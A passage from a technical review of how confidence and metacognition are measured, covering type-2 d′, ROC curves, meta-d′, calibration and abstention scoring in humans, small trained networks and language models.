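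The function z takes a proportion and gives the point below which that proportion of a normal distribution lies, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Since z(0.75) is 0.674 and z(0.30) is −0.524, this agent's type-2 d′ is about 1.20. A score of zero would mean that its bets were unrelated to whether its answers were correct.

In the table, the agent is right on 85 percent of its high bets and 45 percent of its low bets. It earns 450 points on the high bets and loses 14 on the low ones, for a total of 436. It would have earned 240 by always betting high and 160 by always betting low.

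Type-2 d′ has no finite value when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A common correction adds half a trial to every cell of the table, but the score then depends partly on the number of trials. It is better to avoid rates of 0 and 1 in the first place. Schurger, Kim and Cohen (2015), in *Paradoxical Interaction between Ocular Activity, Perception, and Decision Confidence*, had people bet 5 or 20 cents on whether a faint drawing showed a face or a house. They told participants that always betting high was acceptable but always betting low was not, and they excluded people who placed too few high bets to be scored.

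### Sensitivity and willingness to bet

A more cautious agent with the same 280 right answers might bet high on 140 of them and on 14 of its 120 wrong answers.

| Measure | Bold agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Type-2 hit rate | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Type-2 false-alarm rate | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Type-2 d′ | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Accuracy of high bets | 85% | 91% |
| Accuracy of low bets | 45% | 57% |
| High bets on right answers plus low bets on wrong ones | 73.5% | 61.5% |
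| Earnings | 436 | 384 |

Only type-2 d′ stays the same under a stricter threshold, provided that confidence is normally distributed with equal variance for right and wrong answers. The threshold then lowers both z-scores by the same amount, so their difference does not change. Confidence may not be distributed this way, and in Fleming and Dolan's word experiment, type-2 d′ fell for the briefest strings as the stakes rose. It is still much less sensitive to caution than the other measures.

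Those other measures can even rank the agents differently. The cautious agent's high bets are more accurate, but the bold agent earns more. Earnings depend on how many answers are right, how well the bets separate right answers from wrong ones, and how close the agent's threshold is to the one that would earn the most under the payoff matrix. With a different matrix, the cautious agent could earn more.

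The second-to-last row is the proportion of advantageous wagers. Schurger and colleagues used this measure because a single bet can be classified as advantageous or not, whereas d′ can only be calculated from a set of trials. But they first had to rule out a change in the overall share of high bets.

The same weakness affects language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) gave models factual questions and asked them separately whether they knew each answer. A "yes" can be scored like a high bet. Of the three proprietary models, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest agreement between its claims and its correctness, at 90.71 percent, but the lowest type-2 d′, at 0.68, compared with 0.94 for GPT 5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini claimed to know 96 percent of the answers and got 92.68 percent of the questions right, so claiming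 to know every answer would have raised its agreement to 92.68 percent.

A chi-square test of the bets against accuracy is a risky shortcut because it tests only whether the two are associated. For the bold agent, the statistic is about 72, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. If the agent had bet high on 80 of its wrong answers instead of 36, the statistic would be 2.9, and an experimenter who required a significant association would conclude that the agent had no awareness of its errors.

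That conclusion doesn't follow. The agent's type-2 d′ would be 0.24, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.04 to 0.53, which includes both zero and a useful amount of sensitivity. With ten times as many trials in the same proportions, the statistic would be 29. But more trials would not help if payoffs such as even-money odds led the agent to bet high every time. To argue that sensitivity is absent, an experimenter needs a threshold within the agent's range of confidence and an interval narrow enough to exclude any sensitivity that would matter. Even that result would not settle whether sensitivity amounts to awareness.

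### The type-2 ROC curve

When an agent can only bet high or low, the test yields one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. With several stakes or a confidence rating, an experimenter can count every value above a cutoff as "high", compute the two rates, and repeat for each cutoff. Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates gives the type-2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If confidence is uninformative, the points lie on the diagonal. The bold and cautious agents' points lie on almost the same curve above the diagonal, as expected if the agents differ only in their thresholds.

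The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 when confidence is uninformative and 1 when confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. If the normal-curve assumption holds, a d′ of 1.20 corresponds to an area of 0.80.

With only one size of high bet, each agent's results give a single point on the graph, and the usual method joins that point to the corners with straight lines. This gives an area of about 0.73 for the bold agent and 0.69 for the cautious one, so with few levels of confidence, the area also depends on willingness to bet. Comparing either figure with an area computed from a fine-grained signal would be unfair.

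Models may use only a few points on a rating scale that has many. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six language models for verbal confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78 and 92 percent of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. An experimenter should look at the distribution of ratings before interpreting the curve.

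### Correcting for type-1 accuracy

Type-2 scores tend to rise with type-1 accuracy even when the agent makes equally good use of its evidence. In signal detection theory's model of a task with two possible stimuli, each stimulus produces noisy evidence drawn from its own normal curve. The agent answers according to which side of a dividing line the evidence falls on, and its confidence grows with the distance from the line. As the curves move apart, which raises accuracy, wrong answers tend to come from evidence closer to the line and so have lower confidence.

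Type-1 d′ is the distance between the curves in standard deviations. An unbiased agent that is right 70 percent of the time has a type-1 d′ of 1.05. If it uses its evidence ideally and bets high on 75 percent of its right answers, it will also bet high on 54 percent of its wrong ones, which gives a type-2 d′ of 0.57. An ideal agent that is right 90 percent of the time has a type-1 d′ of 2.56. If it also bets high on 75 percent of its right answers, it will bet high on only 17 percent of its wrong ones, which gives a type-2 d′ of 1.61. The type-2 scores differ even though both agents use their evidence ideally.

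To correct for this, the experimenter estimates meta-d′, the type-1 d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed bets or ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the agent's actual d′ gives the M-ratio, which is 1 for both of these ideal agents. A ratio of 0.5 means that the bets are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with half the agent's type-1 sensitivity.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied meta-d′ to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, or whether it was missing a "the", and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged at least 10,000 sentences per task. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings were all informative but fell short of the ideal.

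Across models and tasks, the area under the type-2 ROC curve closely followed type-1 d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9, whereas the M-ratios of GPT-5 and DeepSeek did not differ significantly between tasks. The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. DeepSeek had a larger area when judging sentiment than Mistral had when distinguishing speech from writing, but a smaller M-ratio. Servajean and Servajean add that recent work has questioned whether the M-ratio is fully independent of accuracy and bias, so it probably corrects for them imperfectly.

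The model behind meta-d′ does not fit the bold agent's table well. If its 400 questions had two options each, the agent's type-1 d′ would be 1.05, but its bets would require a meta-d′ of about 2.0. The ratio of 1.9 would mean that its bets contained much more information than its answers. A simpler sign of the poor fit is that the agent is right on only 45 percent of its low bets, because an agent that knew this would switch to the other option on a two-choice question.

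The M-ratio can exceed 1 if the agent receives new information between answering and betting. A more likely explanation is that the questions have more than two possible answers. With four options, 45 percent correct is well above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

### Many options and free text

Meta-d′ needs a type-1 choice between two alternatives, which a free-text question doesn't provide. A question with many options doesn't fit the two-curve model either, since a wrong answer can be any of several alternatives. Some researchers apply meta-d′ anyway by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two stimuli and high confidence as the response "correct". Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, objects that this makes the calculation circular. For the bold agent, the supposed type-1 d′ would be z(0.75) − z(0.30), or 1.20. This is the same quantity as its type-2 d′, so the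 ratio would be 1 however well or badly it bet.

Dai and Wang use this mapping and report M-ratios from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2. By their definitions, the two quantities in the ratio differ only in their cutoffs on the confidence scale, so these figures are hard to interpret as efficiency. Their comparison of rating scales is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the ratio. Accuracy stayed stable across the scales, and for every model the ratings separated right from wrong answers better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on one of 0 to 100. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) also cites M-ratios from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-text answers, which are open to the same objection.

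Cacioli's substitute measures the fraction of uncertainty about correctness that the confidence signal removes. It divides the mutual information between confidence and correctness by the entropy of correctness, which measures uncertainty in bits. Someone who knows only that the bold agent is right 70 percent of the time has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about each answer. Knowing the bet reduces this to 0.75 bits on average, so the bets remove about 15 percent of the uncertainty. The cautious agent's bets remove 12 percent.

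The measure doesn't assume that confidence is normally distributed or require a choice between two alternatives. But when the only options are a high or low bet, it still depends on how willing the agent is to bet, so Cacioli divided confidence into eight levels. Small samples also inflate the estimate. To correct for this, Cacioli shuffled the confidence levels among the answers many times and subtracted the information that appeared by chance.

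The study covered 224,000 answers from four open models with seven to nine billion parameters and measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. On TriviaQA, at the standard sampling setting, this signal removed between 15 percent (Gemma-2) and 30 percent (the base version of Llama-3) of the uncertainty. The area under the ROC curve, a simpler measure, ranged from 0.76 to 0.85 and ranked the models in the same order. Confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four models.

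Accuracy did not reliably predict how informative confidence was. Gemma-2 was the most accurate model on TriviaQA and had the least informative confidence, but on Natural Questions, a second set of factual questions, Mistral's confidence was the least informative. With only four models, the ranking matters less than how it changed after a grading error was corrected. Earlier versions of the paper reported a perfect inverse relation between accuracy and informativeness. Cacioli then found that the automatic grader missed right answers inside longer sentences, rejecting 53 percent of one model's right answers and 26 percent of another's. Correcting this raised Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA from 43 to 56 percent and moved it from first to third in informativeness, and the relation was no longer perfect.

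Anyone scoring free-text bets can make the same mistake. A correct answer that the grader rejects is counted as incorrect, and if it had a high bet, it becomes a false alarm. In a further check, 18.4 percent of the answers that the corrected grader rejected were correct.

To check the normal-curve assumption, researchers can plot the ROC curve with both rates converted to z-scores. If the assumption holds, the points should form a straight line whose slope is the spread of confidence on wrong answers divided by the spread on right answers. Cacioli found nearly straight lines on TriviaQA, but with slopes from 0.78 to 1.18. Unless the slope is 1, type-2 d′ calculated from a single threshold depends on where that threshold is, so a cautious agent and a bold one may differ in d′ even if they lie on the same curve.

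The sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, also affects these scores. In Cacioli's *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the area for Llama-3's base version from 0.75 to 0.86 while its accuracy fell from 59 to 34 percent. That study used the faulty grader, so the exact figures are doubtful. In the corrected analysis, which covered a narrower range of temperatures, confidence became markedly more informative for this model and changed little for the other three. Comparisons should therefore hold the temperature fixed.

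Another way to control for accuracy is to compare conditions in which it barely changes. Park and colleagues did not correct type-2 d′ for accuracy, but one of their fine-tuned models allows this comparison. Training the smallest Qwen2.5 model to recognise which questions it could answer raised its type-2 d′ from 0.20 to 0.93. Because its accuracy fell slightly, from 42.86 to 41.86 percent, better answers cannot explain the improvement. In the next larger model, accuracy rose by more than fifteen points along with d′, so the cause is less clear.

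### From sensitivity to calibration

A high bet from the bold agent shows only that its confidence was above 2/3, so getting 85 percent of those answers right doesn't establish that the agent is calibrated. Establishing calibration requires several thresholds or graded stakes.

Suppose that the experimenter repeats the questions with safe payoffs of 0.5, 0.67 and 0.9, where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one nothing. The agent's choices then place its confidence on each question in a band. Sorting the answers by band might give:

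| Implied confidence | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 90 | 32 | 36% |
| 0.50 to 0.67 | 64 | 38 | 59% |
| 0.67 to 0.90 | 126 | 98 | 78% |
| Above 0.90 | 120 | 112 | 93% |

Each accuracy lies within its band, so the agent is calibrated as far as these thresholds can show. If it had turned down 0.9 on all 246 questions in the lower two rows, its accuracy on them would still be 85 percent, and it would be overconfident. Accuracy estimates are imprecise for bands with few questions. With 64 questions, the 95 percent margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way.

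The sweep works only if the agent's choices are consistent. An agent that takes 0.5 instead of answering a question, but turns down 0.9 to answer the same question, doesn't fit into any band. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 checkpoints (saved versions from successive stages of training) of four open language models, with thresholds stated in the prompt. Between 1.4 and 40.1 percent of questions showed such a reversal, depending on the checkpoint. Experimenters should report that share before they convert choices into confidence.

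Graded stakes measure confidence on a finer scale. Under the quadratic rule, a risk-neutral agent's stake equals its confidence, so the experimenter can compare the average stake in each group of answers with that group's accuracy. Verbal confidence ratings allow the same comparison without a bet. In Dai and Wang's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 on 68 percent of questions but answered only 79 percent of those correctly.

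Researchers often summarise such gaps as expected calibration error, the average distance between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. When ratings cluster on two or three numbers, most bins are nearly empty, and the result depends on the bin boundaries. Expected calibration error also does not measure sensitivity, which is how well confidence distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

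### Filling in the refusals

Unlike betting data, opt-out data don't show whether the agent would have been right on the questions where it had low confidence. Suppose the bold agent can decline and does so on the 154 questions where it would have bet low. The experimenter sees 210 right answers, 36 wrong ones and 154 blanks, but can't calculate type-2 d′ without knowing how many of the blanks the agent would have got right. If it would have got 70 right, its refusals have a type-2 d′ of 1.20, the same as its bets. If it would have got about 131 right, it was as accurate on the questions it declined as on those it answered, and the type-2 d′ is about zero.

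Forced trials on other questions of the same difficulty can give a rough estimate of the missing number. If the agent is right on 70 of 100 forced trials, it would probably have got about 280 of the 400 questions right. That leaves about 70 blanks it would have answered correctly. Sampling error in the forced trials alone gives this estimate a 95 percent margin of about 36 either way.

With a language model, a separate baseline run without the opt-out shows how the model would have answered each question it declined, provided that its answers do not change between runs. Moon obtained this baseline by telling the models never to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* also recorded confidence in the baseline for four models. Verbal confidence from the first phase predicted refusals in later phases, even after controlling for a separate calibrated confidence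 score.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that verbal confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than the calibrated score did. A signal can therefore predict which questions a model declines without being the best predictor of which ones it gets wrong.

### Coverage, accuracy and regret

Coverage is the share of questions that an agent answers. The bold agent has 61.5 percent coverage and 85 percent accuracy. The cautious agent, if it declines where it would have bet low, has 38.5 percent coverage and 91 percent accuracy. Neither pair of figures is better in itself. An experimenter with a graded confidence signal can compare agents at equal coverage by removing the least confident answers step by step and plotting the accuracy of the rest. Based on the bands above, the bold agent's accuracy rises from 70 percent at full coverage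 to 80 percent at 77.5 percent coverage, 85 percent at 61.5 percent coverage and 93 percent at 30 percent coverage.

In Cacioli's corrected results, keeping only the more confident half of each model's answers raised accuracy from 48 to 74 percent for the base version of Llama-3 and from 63 to 80 percent for Gemma-2. Gemma-2 remained more accurate but gained less from this selection. Reports of the area under an accuracy curve should therefore include the model's overall accuracy, since a model with random confidence would have an area equal to its accuracy.

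When the safe payoff is t, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, Moon's formula gives the average gain over always declining:

gain = coverage × (accuracy − t).

When t is 2/3, the bold agent gains 0.115 points per question and the cautious agent gains 0.093. Answering every question would gain 0.033. An agent can be highly accurate when it answers and still gain very little if it rarely answers. With a threshold of 0.75 and an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", Moon's checkpoints were right on 84 percent of the questions they answered. But they answered only 9 percent of the questions, so they gained 0.008 points per question. They would have gained 0.119 if they had answered exactly the questions they got right in the baseline run.

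Regret is the amount an agent loses by departing from the best policy, so it depends on how the experimenter defines "best". *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy that would be best if the model's stated confidence were correct. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and declining earns 0, so the confidence threshold for answering is 0.9. If a model states 80 percent confidence and answers anyway, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, which is one point worse than declining. Dividing that regret by the range of payoffs, which is 10, gives a normalised regret of 0.1, equal to the difference between the model's stated confidence and the threshold.

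Normalised regret measures how consistent a model's choices are with its stated confidence, so an overconfident model can do well on it. Wang and colleagues tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. With penalties of 10 or more, Qwen3-Next-Think had the lowest normalised regret, 0.025, because its stated confidence averaged 94 percent and, judged by that confidence, answering was seldom a large mistake. Its normalised earnings were −0.79, while declining every question would have earned zero. GPT-5-nano, whose stated confidence averaged 51 percent, had the highest regret, 0.368, because it did not act on that confidence. The confidence was still useful, since applying the best policy to it would have raised the model's earnings from −0.688 to −0.004.

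Moon's selection regret uses the actual grades instead. It compares the questions that a model declines with the same number of questions ranked lowest by another confidence signal. Suppose the bold agent declines 154 questions, 70 of which it would have got right. If only 55 of the 154 answers with the lowest answer-token probability are right, its selection regret is (70 − 55)/154, or about 0.10. Because both sets are the same size, the agent's overall caution doesn't affect the comparison.

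Moon's rival signal was the probability a model gave, when asked in a new conversation, that its answer was correct. On average, the checkpoints declined about seven more right answers per hundred refusals than they would have by following this signal. The result was fragile, since the difference ranged from −0.290 to 0.188 across checkpoints and the average moved to 0.013 or 0.148 under two ways of handling answers that changed between runs.

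## Networks trained on the tasks

Researchers have used two designs for networks that bet or opt out. In the first, a single network learns from reward alone when to take the safe option. In the second, a separate network, called a monitor, learns to bet on the main network's answers. Most of these models date from 2007 to 2020 and are tiny by current standards. They are still useful for interpreting the tests because the experimenter knows every input, connection and reward, and can work out why a network passes.

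### Learning from reward alone

In *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, Song, Yang and Wang trained a recurrent network on a simulated version of Kiani and Shadlen's dot task. The network's 100 units feed back into one another, so it can carry information forward in time. Every 10 milliseconds, it receives a fixation signal and two noisy numbers, the evidence for left and for right. It then keeps fixating or chooses left, right or, when available, the sure option. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, 0.7 for the sure option and −1 for responding too early. As in the monkey experiment, the sure option appears on a random half of the trials, during a delay after the motion.

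Experimenters usually train networks by supervised learning, supplying the desired output for every trial. This works for left and right, because the experimenter knows which way the dots moved. It doesn't suit the sure option, because the settings of a trial don't determine whether declining is best. Two trials with the same motion strength and duration can differ in their noise. The network should answer if the evidence clearly favours one side and decline if it is evenly balanced. Labelling every trial with weak motion "decline" would teach the network to rely on motion strength instead of the evidence on that trial. To supply correct labels, the experimenter would have to calculate the probability of success from the noisy evidence on each trial, which would give the network the solution it is supposed to learn.

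Song and colleagues used a policy-gradient method called REINFORCE instead. The network's output is a probability for each action, and it picks an action at random according to those probabilities. After a batch of trials, the algorithm changes the connections in proportion to

Σ (gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action) × (reward still to come − predicted reward),

where the sum runs over the steps of each trial. The first factor is the direction of change that would make the chosen action more likely. The second determines whether the connections move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. A separate value network makes the prediction from the decision network's activity and the actions taken so far.

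Suppose the evidence is evenly balanced, so any answer has a 50 percent chance of being right, and the value network predicts a reward of 0.6. The sure option pays 0.7, which is 0.1 more than predicted, so training makes the network more likely to choose it. A right answer pays 1, which is 0.4 more than predicted, and a wrong one pays 0, which is 0.6 less. The average is 0.1 less than predicted, so training makes answering less likely. When the evidence gives a 90 percent chance of being right, answering earns 0.2 more than the sure option on average, and training favours answering. The network therefore learns to take the sure option when the evidence is weak, even though it is never trained on a target level of confidence.

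The trained network reproduced the two main features of the monkeys' behaviour. It took the sure option more often when the motion was weak or brief, and when it declined the option, it was more accurate than on trials without the option. An example unit had intermediate activity when the network took the sure option, as did the monkeys' parietal neurons. The overall frequency of sure choices is less informative, because the researchers chose a stopping target for training at which the network accepted the option 40 to 50 percent of the time.

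Song and colleagues take the accuracy advantage as a sign that the network used an internal sense of uncertainty and not just the difficulty of the stimulus. As with the monkeys, though, the network could be responding to differences between noisy inputs with the same motion strength and duration. Replaying the same input while the network's internal noise varies can test this.

In a version of the task without the sure option, the value network's predicted reward can serve as a measure of confidence because it equals the probability of being right. Adding the option breaks this equality. Before the network is shown whether it can decline, the ideal prediction is 0.5p + 0.5 × max(p, 0.7), where p is the network's confidence. Once the option has appeared, the ideal prediction is 0.7 for every p below 0.7, so confidence levels of 0.5 and 0.6 give the same prediction.

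The decision network also never receives the value network's output. Removing the value network after training would therefore not change any choices, although training without it is much less reliable. An experimenter could find a signal in the value network that tracks errors well but does not influence the decision network's choices.

### Learning by prediction

A network can also learn the task without maximising reward if someone supplies the rule for declining. In *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making*, Zhang, Cheng and Yang (2020) trained a network with 128 hidden units (those between input and output) to predict the next event in a sequence of sensory inputs, actions and rewards. They borrowed this approach from language processing.

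A formula generated the choices in the training sequences. It used the total evidence for left minus the total evidence for right. When the sure target was available, the formula selected it unless the absolute value of this difference exceeded 5 + 2.5t, where t is the number of time steps. A difference of 12 after two steps led to an answer, because the threshold was 10. The same difference after four steps led to the sure target, because the threshold had risen to 15. Raising the threshold over time is reasonable because strong motion would have produced a larger difference by then.

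After 750,000 training trials, the network chose its own actions and showed the same two behavioural features as the monkeys. The hidden units that signalled its choice also signalled its confidence. On average, 89 of the 128 units responded differently before left and right choices, and these units settled at an intermediate level when the network took the sure target. The network thus took the sure target when the signal for either answer was weak.

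That intermediate activity is almost inevitable. If a unit follows the accumulated evidence, and the network declines when the evidence is nearly balanced, the unit's average activity on declined trials must lie between its levels for left and right. Finding this pattern in a network or a brain links declining to the evidence, but it doesn't show that a further process evaluates the decision. Because the formula supplied the threshold, Zhang and colleagues' network learned to copy a confidence-based policy, whereas Song's network had to discover one.

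### A second network that places the bets

Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007) had already used a separate monitor in *Consciousness and metarepresentation*. They trained a first network to recognise digits made of seven bars, as on a digital watch. Its 100 hidden units fed a second network with two outputs, a high bet and a low bet. They used supervised learning to train the second network to bet high when the first network was right and low when it was wrong.

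The share of advantageous bets (high on right answers and low on wrong ones) started above half, fell to chance around the fortieth pass through the digits and then rose again. This curve partly reflects how often the first network was right. Before training, the first network gets about one digit in ten right, so the second network can make advantageous bets about 90 percent of the time by always betting low. Once the first network gets most digits right, always betting high also does well. Cleeremans and colleagues found that the second network did bet mostly low at first and later developed a strategy of betting high. High scores early or late in training are therefore weak evidence that the second network could distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

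Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), in *Know thyself*, used monitors to simulate the three experiments by Persaud, McLeod and Cowey. They were studying the mechanisms behind measures of awareness and do not claim that the networks are conscious. For the blindsight and artificial grammar tasks, the first network was an autoassociator, which learns to reproduce its input as its output. A comparator layer calculated the difference between each input unit and the matching output unit, and two betting units took weighted sums of these differences. Supervised training adjusted the weights to produce high bets after correct responses and low bets after errors.

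In the blindsight simulation, the networks learned to find the stimulus and to bet at the same time. The researchers then added noise to the input to simulate faint stimuli. In the grammar simulation, the monitor first learned to bet on random patterns. The researchers then reset the first network and froze the monitor, so it could not learn anything specific to the grammar. To represent people who did not know the rules, they trained the first network briefly, and to represent people who did, they trained it for longer.

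Pasquali and colleagues compared the networks with human subjects by the share of advantageous bets. The table adds type-2 d′, calculated from their percentages as if all trials in a condition were pooled. GY's blindsight figures are for locating a stimulus, so they differ from his results in detecting a grating.

| Condition | Advantageous bets, human | Advantageous bets, networks | Type-2 d′, human | Type-2 d′, networks |
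|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindsight, faint stimuli | 32% | 48.5% | −0.25 | 0.99 |
| Blindsight, clear stimuli | 80% | 66% | 1.68 | 1.09 |
| Grammar, rules unknown | 49% | 56% | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Grammar, rules known | 73% | 65% | 1.20 | 1.05 |

On faint stimuli, the networks' bets were considerably sensitive to whether their answers were right. They were right on 94 percent of their high bets and 72 percent of their low ones. Pasquali and colleagues describe the networks' wagering as chance because they bet high when right or low when wrong on only 48.5 percent of trials. That score was poor because the networks bet low on 69 percent of trials although they were right on 78.5 percent. Clearer stimuli made them bet high more often but barely changed their sensitivity, whereas GY's type-2 d′ rose from slightly below zero to 1.68. The simulation therefore reproduces the improvement in GY's bets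 mainly by making the networks less cautious, while his own bets became far more informative.

The grammar simulation fits the human data better, since sensitivity rises in both people and networks. However, the networks with longer training got 98 percent of the strings right, compared with 73 percent for people. These networks' type-2 d′ therefore depends on very few errors, and they would have raised their share of advantageous bets from 65 to 98 percent by always betting high.

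The comparator also gives the monitor an unusual advantage. An autoassociator's correct output is its input, so the difference between its input and its actual output is close to a direct measure of its error. A network answering a trivia question has no copy of the right answer to compare with its own. Pasquali and colleagues see the comparator as a strength because it bases the bet on how well the first network has reproduced its input, whereas signal detection models typically base both the answer and the bet on the strength of the same signal. The comparator does separate the two judgments, but only in tasks that give it the correct output to compare with the network's own.

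The Iowa gambling task provides no such comparison, because the player sees the outcome only after choosing a deck. For this simulation, the monitor took the first network's hidden units as input and learned to bet high when the chosen card won and low when it lost. With a low learning rate, its bets lagged behind the improvement in deck choices, as people's did. With a high rate, its bets followed the choices closely, as did those of people whom the experimenters had questioned about the decks. Pasquali and colleagues set the learning rates themselves, so the simulation shows only that a slow monitor could produce the human lag.

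### Does a monitor improve the main task?

Later work has tested whether adding a monitor helps the first network learn. Vargas, Kastel and colleagues studied an architecture called MAPS, in a paper included in the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). MAPS combines a comparator and betting units with a "cascade", in which activation builds up gradually over 50 steps. They switched the monitor and the cascade on and off in versions of the blindsight and grammar tasks and in two simple video games, Seaquest and Asterix. In the games, the monitor's target was a high bet if the latest reward exceeded a moving average of recent rewards, and a low bet otherwise.

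| Task | Neither | Monitor only | Cascade only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindsight (accuracy) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Grammar (accuracy) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Seaquest (reward) | 1.21 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 6.15 |
| Asterix (reward) | 2.49 | 5.48 | 1.59 | 5.77 |

In the two perceptual tasks, with 450 runs, most of the gain came from the cascade. The monitor alone did not significantly change accuracy on the blindsight task and raised accuracy on the grammar task by three percentage points. In Seaquest, the monitor alone did not help and the cascade alone reduced the reward, but together they increased it fivefold.

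The game results come from only three runs per condition. Vargas and colleagues report a significant z-score of 2.15 for the full version in Asterix, above the usual cutoff of 1.96. A t-test comparing two groups of three runs would require about 2.8, so the evidence is weaker than the z-score implies.

A monitor without the cascade was also tested in four games with several agents. In one, where agents claim territory by painting walls, the average reward rose from 63.5 to 76.5, a significant gain over ten runs. In the other three, it rose slightly or not at all. In three of the four games, the agents still earned less than the best agent from earlier work.

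All these scores measure performance on the main task, so they do not show how well the bets separated good actions from bad ones. A monitor could bet very well without improving the first network's answers. It could also help despite betting poorly, for example if learning to bet leads the first network to represent useful information.

### Why trained networks pass so easily

If an agent earns more reward by betting well, training tends to make it use any available signal that predicts reward, as long as the algorithm can find it. Good bets after training therefore show that the agent learned to use such a signal, but not which one.

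Suppose a network receives brief and long motion stimuli equally often and is right on 90 percent of long trials, regardless of the noise. The evidence is clear on half of the brief trials, where the network is right 80 percent of the time, and balanced on the other half, where it is right 50 percent of the time. The sure option is always available and gives a reward of 0.7.

| Policy | Average reward | Accuracy when answering |
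|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 0.775 | 77.5% |
| Decline all brief trials | 0.80 | 90% |
| Decline brief trials with balanced evidence | 0.825 | 87% |

A network that learned only to decline brief trials would earn more than one that always answered, and it would have the highest accuracy on the questions it accepted, even though it used only a surface cue, the trial's duration. A network that also used the evidence would earn only another 0.025 per trial, so training might stop before the network learned to do so. Brief trials alone would distinguish these two policies, because only the network that uses the evidence ever answers them.

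A signal learned from reward still meets the functional definition of confidence if it follows the probability that the agent is right. But passing the test on which the agent was trained is weak evidence that it had the ability before training, or that it could use the signal for anything else. The same limit applies to Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys, which also learned from reward when to take the sure target.

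The inference is weaker still for a supervised monitor, which receives the correct bet for every training example. Its success shows that the activity it reads contains information about the first network's errors, but the first network may not use that information. Failure is also ambiguous, since a monitor in the gambling simulation bet poorly for a time only because it learned slowly.

### Changing the network after training

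A network trained with a sure option worth 0.7 may have learned only to sort trials into those to answer and those to decline. Changing the payoff will not reveal whether it has a finer signal if the network doesn't receive the payoff as an input, because with fixed connections it will keep choosing as before. The experimenter can instead make the sure payoff an input and train the network with values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. If its indifference point moves to about 0.7 when that payoff is first presented, the network has a graded signal that it can compare with a new threshold.

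Song and colleagues varied payoffs in another task, where networks chose between different amounts of two juices. They set the rewards so that one unit of juice A was worth 2.2 units of juice B in one case and 4.1 in the other. The trained networks were indifferent at 2.0 and 4.0 units. Rewards can thus set a network's indifference point fairly accurately. But these networks learned each exchange rate through training, so the result doesn't show that a network can adjust to a new payoff without further training.

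Adding internal noise can show whether a network's choice to take the sure option depends on more than the input. The experimenter presents the same input many times while random noise alters the activity of the network's units. If the choice depends on the input alone, it will be unrelated to the errors the noise causes. If the network is more accurate when it turns down the sure option than on forced trials, where the same input is shown but the sure option isn't offered, the choice must depend on its internal state.

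How often the agent declines is a poor measure here. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, noise added to the evidence from very weak motion tends to push the total away from zero in either direction, so the agent would decline less often while making more errors. It would be overconfident, but it could still decline more often on trials where it would have been wrong. A threshold on noisy evidence is enough to produce this result, so an agent can pass the noise test without a separate monitor.

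Lesions can test whether a network has a separate mechanism for confidence. In a two-network model, cutting the connection to the monitoring network leaves the answers intact but makes the bets uninformative. Pasquali and colleagues chose not to simulate blindsight this way because the result would be obvious. A lesion is more informative in a single network trained on reward, where the design doesn't determine the result. The experimenter can silence different groups of units and look for one whose loss makes refusals unrelated to errors without reducing accuracy. Finding such a group would suggest that the network had developed a partly separate mechanism for declining. The MAPS comparisons instead removed the monitor before training, so they tested whether it helped the network learn.

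Zhang and colleagues lesioned a network that performed a different task, in which it watched a series of shapes and decided when to stop and choose left or right. Cutting the outputs of units that favoured one direction biased the choices without changing their timing. Cutting the outputs of units that delayed a response made the network choose sooner and less accurately, although its choices still mostly agreed with the evidence it had seen. These units affected accuracy only indirectly, by giving the network time to gather evidence. A lesion could likewise worsen a network's bets by making its answers less accurate, so experimenters should compare type-2 scores at similar levels of type-1 performance.

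## Letting a language model decline or delegate

The small networks learned when to decline from rewards or labels that the experimenter supplied. With a language model, the experimenter can add an opt-out to the prompt and record which questions it declines. The developer may have trained the model to admit ignorance, but the experimenter has not trained it on the test, so a good result is less likely to come from practice.

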